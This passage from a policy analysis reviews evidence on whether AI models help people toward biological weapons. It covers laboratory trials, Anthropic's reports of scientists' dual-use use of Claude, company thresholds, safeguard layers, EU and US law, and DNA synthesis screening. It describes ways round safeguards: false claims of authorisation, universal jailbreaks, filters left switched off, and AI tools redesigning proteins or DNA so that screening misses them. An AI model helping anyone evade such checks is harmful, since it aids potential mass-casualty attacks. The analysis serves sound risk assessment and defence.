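This only partly supports Brent and McKelvey's position. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. It is also unknown whether the people with wrong plans would have done as well as the 12 who succeeded if their plans had been right, since people who spot bad advice may also be better at laboratory work. And a better answer to an old question is only a written-task result, because no new novice has tried to act on that answer in the laboratory.

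More than half of the trial's control group taught themselves cell culture, which is supposed to depend on mentoring because it takes clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. This result supports Jia and colleagues. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the view that people learn manual work better by watching than by reading. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

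Some of the shortfall may be due to how people used the models. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although everyone had taken four hours of training. But heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter users, so more practice might not have made much difference.

Participants in the trial also did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks, which made the work easier than a real attempt, though the eight-week limit and the ban on outside help made it harder. The most obvious limit is that the models were the best available in mid-2025, and GPT-5, the strongest new model, became available only in the last weeks.

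No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Such trials are slow and expensive to run, as one of the Active Site trial's authors explains in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Active Site's took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay recommends a new trial about every six months, to check whether benchmark scores still reflect how well novices do at the bench. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts may well be too low, because they were made before the reanalysis traced many of the failures to errors that newer models avoid.

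Earlier laboratory studies can't fill the gap. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with an OpenAI model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. The figures for second attempts are inconsistent, because one internet-only participant finished at the first attempt and one more at the second, but the reported total is three.

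The pilot is more useful for what its observers saw. An earlier version of the assistant, which could handle video and speech, repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This is a small example of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that general instructions have to be adapted to a particular laboratory, although the problem seemed to disappear when the team switched models. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on describing how AI helps rather than seek statistical significance. The Active Site reanalysis shows the value of such description, but measuring how much AI helps still requires a reasonably large control group.

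The UK AI Security Institute has also reported on novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues group that work with earlier hands-on studies, which had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both, so it adds little to the estimate of how much difference AI makes.

### People who already have the skills

All of these trials tested novices. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, argues that this is the wrong group to watch, because AI will give dangerous help to experts first and that help matters more. Trained scientists can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and act on the reply. If a lack of hands-on skill is what stops people from turning good advice into results, trained scientists don't face that barrier.

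There is now some evidence that such people want the help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of working scientists who used Claude for dual-use biology despite the company's regional restrictions. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked requests related to a funding application for research that would enhance a virus. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Filters confined that work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical. In a third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire funding application for a study of how certain viruses evade the immune system. The other two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely with medical aims.

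Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It chose the cases because they were notable. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check its reading of the cases.

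The cases are weak evidence of uplift. There is no control group, and nobody knows how long the funding application would have taken without Claude or whether the research it proposed would work. The cases do show that people with training, laboratories and probably the relevant samples are using these models for research that could be turned to harm. In at least one case, the model did a substantial part of the intellectual work. The toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from known weapons of catastrophic potential. The company concluded that filters alone cannot distinguish good uses from bad at this level, and that it would have to limit who gets access.

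Whether experts gain more from AI than novices is a separate question from whether they are more dangerous. Novices have more room for uplift because they start with a lower chance of success. A trained team that already had an 80 per cent chance of producing a known threat could gain at most 20 percentage points, so a trial that counted successes might find little expert uplift even from an excellent model. Experts would more likely benefit by saving time, by no longer having to recruit certain specialists, or by producing designs that nobody had managed before.

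There is little evidence on those gains. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This suggests that even trained people still face a bottleneck at the bench. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect this, because experts can interpret a model's output better than novices but still have to test it. However, ordinary research is only a rough guide to misuse, and an average across many fields could hide large gains in a few.

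No published laboratory trial seems to have measured AI uplift in trained scientists on tasks relevant to weapons. According to the essay for METR, pilots of such trials should begin now but are likely to be substantially harder than the novice trial. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define in advance, and the work needs closer oversight because a stand-in task realistic enough to test an expert may itself produce dangerous knowledge.

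## Deciding what follows: company thresholds, safeguards and law

A laboratory trial takes a year or more, but developers release new models every few months, so they have to choose safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. They can follow a proof rule, adding safeguards once tests have shown that a model gives dangerous uplift, or a doubt rule, adding them once tests can no longer exclude the possibility.

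The rules disagree whenever a study is inconclusive, which is often. Suppose a developer decides that doubling novices' success rate would be dangerous. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The proof rule requires no safeguards, because most of the interval lies below 2, but the doubt rule requires them, because some of it lies above 2. A trial four times as large with the same success rates would have given an interval of about 0.44 to 1.44, and neither rule would have required safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for a large trial under the doubt rule and to run a small one under the proof rule.

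Which rule is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that the model gives dangerous uplift, H the harm to expect if it does and nobody adds safeguards, r the share of that harm which safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

p × r × H > C, or p > C ÷ (r × H).

If the harm is 200 times the cost of safeguards that would prevent half of it, the developer should act once p passes 1 per cent. No one knows the real figures, but the harm from a weapon that could start a pandemic is so large that waiting for proof is hard to defend. Acting without proof might cost more than it saves if the weapon could hurt only a few people.

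Safeguards can also block legitimate research. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from researchers. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for better filters before release would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85 per cent, but Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology or drug development. Such work can look dangerous even when its purpose is legitimate. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

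### The doubt rule in use

Anthropic applied the doubt rule in May 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out from its small trials that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift. It therefore released the model under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic (2025) described the restrictions on use as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks.

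A month later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) argued that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". The company expected its upcoming models to reach the level it calls High, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as the first to do so. It had already added early versions of the safeguards to models below that level, partly to find problems with the safeguards in use.

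The developers' thresholds are similar, but not the same:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice actors with basic relevant training" | "Meaningful assistance" | Biological or chemical threats |
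| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | All four classes |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute" for rare specialists | New chemical or biological weapons |

None of these wordings contains a number, so two companies with the same test results could reach different decisions. Amazon's rule is more exact because it sets a minimum gain of a tenth of the scale. The thresholds also differ in scope. Anthropic's threshold in May 2025 covered all four classes of weapon, but CB-1, CB-2 and OpenAI's High leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. A finding like Amazon's, of material uplift only for radiological weapons, would not cross any of those three thresholds.

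Anthropic's CB-1 decision is close to routine for its current models. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section says that this is hard to establish with full confidence and that the company treats its recent models as if they had them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the notable level. Anthropic also writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This saves effort, but it is a practical drawback of the doubt rule, because a developer that already has safeguards in place has less reason to find out how large the uplift is.

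CB-2 is now the difficult threshold to judge. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups uplift towards new weapons. In June, it also put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called the judgement much less clear. The contents list of the August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that Anthropic has also revised the threshold. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but it makes models harder to compare.

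One of the tests behind the Mythos 5.1 decision paired PhD biologists with specialists in using language models and asked them to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams with general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. That looks like a model replacing expertise, which is the concern of CB-2. But the test had only five biologists and no team working without the model, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the model. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because its original ideas were weak and its strategic judgement was poor, but applied the stricter biology safeguards anyway.

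A similar exercise followed for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such documents closely, agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. The complaint is fair because a threshold that rests on an overall impression of several tests can be sensible, but outsiders cannot check it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* likewise found that the decision depended mostly on tests with human participants, which are slow to run and hard for others to repeat.

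In late November Anthropic went beyond safeguards on particular models by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause has no fixed end, and Amodei's statement did not single out biology. Anthropic is separately delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that this delay did not follow from any particular incident.

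### What each layer of safeguards does

Developers first train the model to refuse. OpenAI's models are meant to decline openly harmful requests and to answer dual-use ones in general terms that an expert can understand but a novice cannot follow. Refusal training costs little and works wherever the model runs, but it depends on the model's judgement of the person asking, which users can mislead. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

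Filters are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow, generates training examples from them and trains the filter on those examples. It then sets the boundary with a safety margin, so the filter also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. Even a good filter blocks far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose that ten of a million biology requests come from people planning harm, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It will stop nine or ten dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better filter can reduce both. After Anthropic's August update, the number of rerouted requests fell by 85 per cent. Anthropic says the updated filter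 still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the drop alone does not show how many dangerous ones now get through.

Filters also work only when they are switched on. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web reported that chats with the company's contractors had gone without the biological filters for eleven months. This was an administrative failure, which testing the filters would not have revealed.

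Companies monitor usage for patterns that a single request would not show. At OpenAI, a blocked answer also triggers an automated review and, where necessary, a human one. The company can then suspend the account and, in the worst cases, tell the police. Monitoring can catch someone who spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions, but perhaps only after the model has answered some of them. None of the biological misuse in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved Fable or Mythos models. This may be because their stricter safeguards deter people, or only because the models were new.

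Vetted access is meant to give scientists back the capabilities that filters block. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its Life Sciences Verification Program, and by default keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI says it is developing similar access for vetted institutions. The arrangement suits a university or drug company better than an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country. It also gives access to trained scientists, whom novice trials leave out. Vetting can confirm that someone is a virologist, but Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist was also a virologist, and Anthropic's own cases of dual-use research involved working scientists.

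If each of three layers missed one attempt in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. Real misses are partly related, since a disguise that gets past the model's own safeguards may also get past the filter. The most serious case is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any request. Both companies pay people to look for these weaknesses, and OpenAI pairs biologists with specialists in attacking models because few people have both skills. Both companies also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without any filter.

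Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, safeguards on closed models mostly delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. A delay of a few months may still be valuable if governments use it to strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker has.

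### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest rules in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the weights openly. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

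The Act does not define an unacceptable level of CBRN uplift. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to always assess CBRN risk, define levels of risk in advance, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a developer that does not sign must still show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in some other way. Companies still set their own thresholds, but a regulator can now ask them to justify their choice.

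California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes largely the same approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It was signed in December 2025, amended in 2026, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

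| Law | What counts as catastrophic | Can the regulator stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, with no figure | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California; the version first passed said 100 people | No |

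California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, but excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. This is a rough version of the uplift comparison, though it covers only information, not the speed or troubleshooting that a model might add. The law also sets a much lower bar for catastrophe than Anthropic's policy. According to the February risk report, the policy is concerned with harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would count under California's law but might not under the policy. Anthropic handles the difference in a separate compliance document.

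No federal statute sets such duties. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026), describes three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. None would override stronger state laws.

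Amodei wants legislation of broadly this kind. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he was calling for compulsory testing for biological weapons risk, which would go further than President Trump's executive order on AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, including SecureBio, whose staff re-examined the Active Site trial. These evaluators can see results that a company would not publish, which partly answers the complaint about unclear thresholds. But the company admits them voluntarily, and only a law could require it to keep doing so.

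### Controls that do not depend on the model

Many barriers work the same way whether an attacker used a chatbot or a textbook, and the law already requires several of them. States license nuclear material and strong radioactive sources, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare and control listed chemicals, and American laboratories must register before they hold certain pathogens and toxins.

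The gap is in the screening of synthetic DNA, which companies make to order and ship to customers. Screening means comparing each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. It did not cover privately funded buyers, and an executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. Britain has issued voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act of December 2025, but the Parliament and the member states must adopt the proposal before it becomes binding.

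People who doubt that AI gives much uplift have a good case for funding screening first. Screening protects against attackers who use open-weight models and those who use no AI. It acts at the acquisition stage, when an attacker needs a physical product, and does not depend on guessing intentions from a conversation. If a supplier questions a scientist's order, the scientist can usually explain it, but a scientist blocked by an AI model's filter may have nobody to ask. Suppliers that do not screen weaken the protection that others provide, but a law could fix this fairly cheaply.

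DNA screening has gaps of its own. It does not cover chemical or radiological weapons, or organisms obtained without ordering DNA. AI may also make it less reliable. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved the software, it still missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work. In a test of whether it could design DNA that would pass screening and still function, Claude Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real success and plans to drop it, so the result is weak evidence, but it suggests that the safety of AI models and the safety of DNA suppliers are linked.

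An attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, which is another reason to use both filters and screening. If filters halved the chance of producing a weapon and screening independently halved the chance of acquiring what it requires, the overall chance would fall to a quarter of its original level. The two measures seldom compete for the same money, since AI companies pay for filters, while suppliers and governments pay for screening. They do compete for lawmakers' attention, and the sceptics have a stronger case there, because compulsory screening would be worth having even if every later trial found that AI gave novices no uplift.
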